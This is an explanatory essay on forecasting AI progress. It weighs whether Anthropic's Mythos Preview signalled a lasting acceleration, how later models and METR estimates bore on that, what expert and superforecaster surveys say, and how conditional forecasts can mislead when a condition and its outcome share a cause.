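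The post's author then put two possibilities into the AI Futures Model. If the time horizon doubled every month from then on, SAR would arrive around February 2027. If Mythos Preview was an outlier but the doubling time still fell from three months to two, SAR would arrive around August 2027. The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028.

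### A larger model, or a different set of tests

Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought the most plausible were a fluke, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat an increase like that with every release. However, Greenblatt guessed that the training run used about 10^27 operations, which is close to the industry's long-run trend, though it might still be high for Anthropic.

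The choice of benchmarks could also have exaggerated the jump. Anthropic called this its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely. Todd reports an outside estimate that put the model on trend on the public ECI, but one of his readers pointed out that it only converts Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so it isn't independent evidence. The estimate still allows a comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models, and next to them Anthropic looks more like a company catching up.

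Todd's other two explanations were that AI had learned general skills for long tasks and that it had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Anthropic rejected the second explanation for the gains it could identify, which it attributed to human research after interviewing the people involved. The fourfold gain in its staff survey came from using Mythos Preview, but only earlier, weaker models could have helped to build that model.

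Combined growth can appear to speed up even when no single company is growing faster. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic roughly 10-fold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic had come to make up more of it. Similarly, a trend line through the best models over time, whichever company made them, can bend when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

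### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell on the old trend line, and so did Opus 4.8. Neither changed the estimated acceleration, because Anthropic's calculation uses only models that set a new record. That rule makes some sense because Opus models belong to a smaller family. But it also means that ordinary models released soon after a surprisingly good one can't flatten the line it steepened.

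Claude Mythos 5 was a fairer test. In June it scored 2.4 points higher than the best version of Mythos Preview. The old slope predicts a gain of about 2.6 points over two months. Anthropic's lowest slope estimate, 28.8 points a year, predicts 4.8, and its highest predicts 11. Anthropic argued that if gains were compounding, the new model should have moved further from the old trend, and concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the line upwards without changing its slope.

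That result is strong evidence against the steepest slope but not against a doubling. A forecaster who had thought a jump and a slope of 28.8 equally likely should raise the probability of a jump only from 50% to about 60% after the June result, assuming that Anthropic's error ranges are accurate and that the errors in the two scores are independent.

In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend line, but Anthropic called the evidence "not conclusive". By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after about three months, when even the old slope would have added nearly 4. Anthropic then wrote that the evidence suggested a one-time event. The question mattered to the company because of the threshold in its safety policy.

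Two months later, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The jump explains part of this, since adding its 6 points to the usual 15 points a year gives 21, or 1.4 times the usual gain. The rest would have to come from a steeper slope or from measurement error. A forecaster who had concluded in September that the jump was a one-off would have had good reasons, but would still have needed to reconsider in November.

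### Asking about an acceleration in advance

Forecasters can also ask people how likely an acceleration is before there is any sign of one, and then work out how it would change the date. Suppose a milestone is nine years away at the present pace, or three years away if progress soon becomes three times as fast. If one person thinks the acceleration has a 20% chance of happening and another thinks it has an 8% chance, both still have a median of nine years. A forecaster who publishes only the median therefore hides their disagreement about how likely the three-year wait is.

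Those percentages come from a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 18 participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding general forecasting records. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements to training after the first stage were the most likely source of an acceleration, and that a sharp speed-up in physical compute was unlikely.

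The participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' estimate barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. These answers suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would soon get that good, and much less about what would happen if it did. Both groups would have learned little from success at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

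With only eight experts, the median depends on the two middle answers, and METR presents the results as only suggestive. The study has nevertheless become a standard reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to show that experts disagree, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the best evidence for acceleration, alongside a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

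### How well surveys keep up

In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate the chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Among the leading AI researchers surveyed, the medians were 5% and 50%.

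Forecasters' dates can move a long way after a breakthrough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. A one-time jump in capabilities would normally justify a much smaller change than 13 years, so presumably respondents had either changed their view of the rate of progress or never held their earlier answers very firmly.

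In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey round about AI's effect on AI research. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. A reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the apparent five-year leap was a difference of four problems.

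For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, some of whom they found through publications on self-improving AI, so the group may have been unusually interested in the subject. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve more of the best coding or research AI systems for internal use. If they do, a lasting change in the rate of progress could begin inside a company well before it appears in public scores.

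### When the condition and the outcome share a cause

Conditional answers are easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, there is an 80% chance that research speeds up threefold and a 90% chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2030. If it is hard, those chances are 5% and 10%. Suppose also that in either case the speed-up has no effect on whether AI reaches the milestone by 2030.

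This forecaster starts with a 30% chance of the milestone by 2030. The forecaster should raise that to 77% if research speeds up threefold and lower it to 15% if it doesn't. The speed-up causes none of this difference and is only a sign that research is easy to automate. The 77% is still the right answer for someone who sees research speed up and wants to update the forecast, but it would badly mislead a government that wanted to know how much time it could gain by preventing the speed-up.

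Forecasters can also easily count the same news twice when two pieces of evidence share a cause. After Mythos Preview, they had both its AECI score and the staff survey. Both were high partly because the model was good at coding, so a forecaster who moved their date earlier for the score, and then again by the same reasoning for the survey, would have moved it too far.

People may also imagine different things when they answer the same conditional question. In METR's pilot, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, did not converge even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

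One remedy is to include the suspected common cause in the question. In the example above, the forecaster would say 90% if research is easy to automate and 10% if it is hard, with or without the speed-up, so the speed-up would no longer appear to have an effect.
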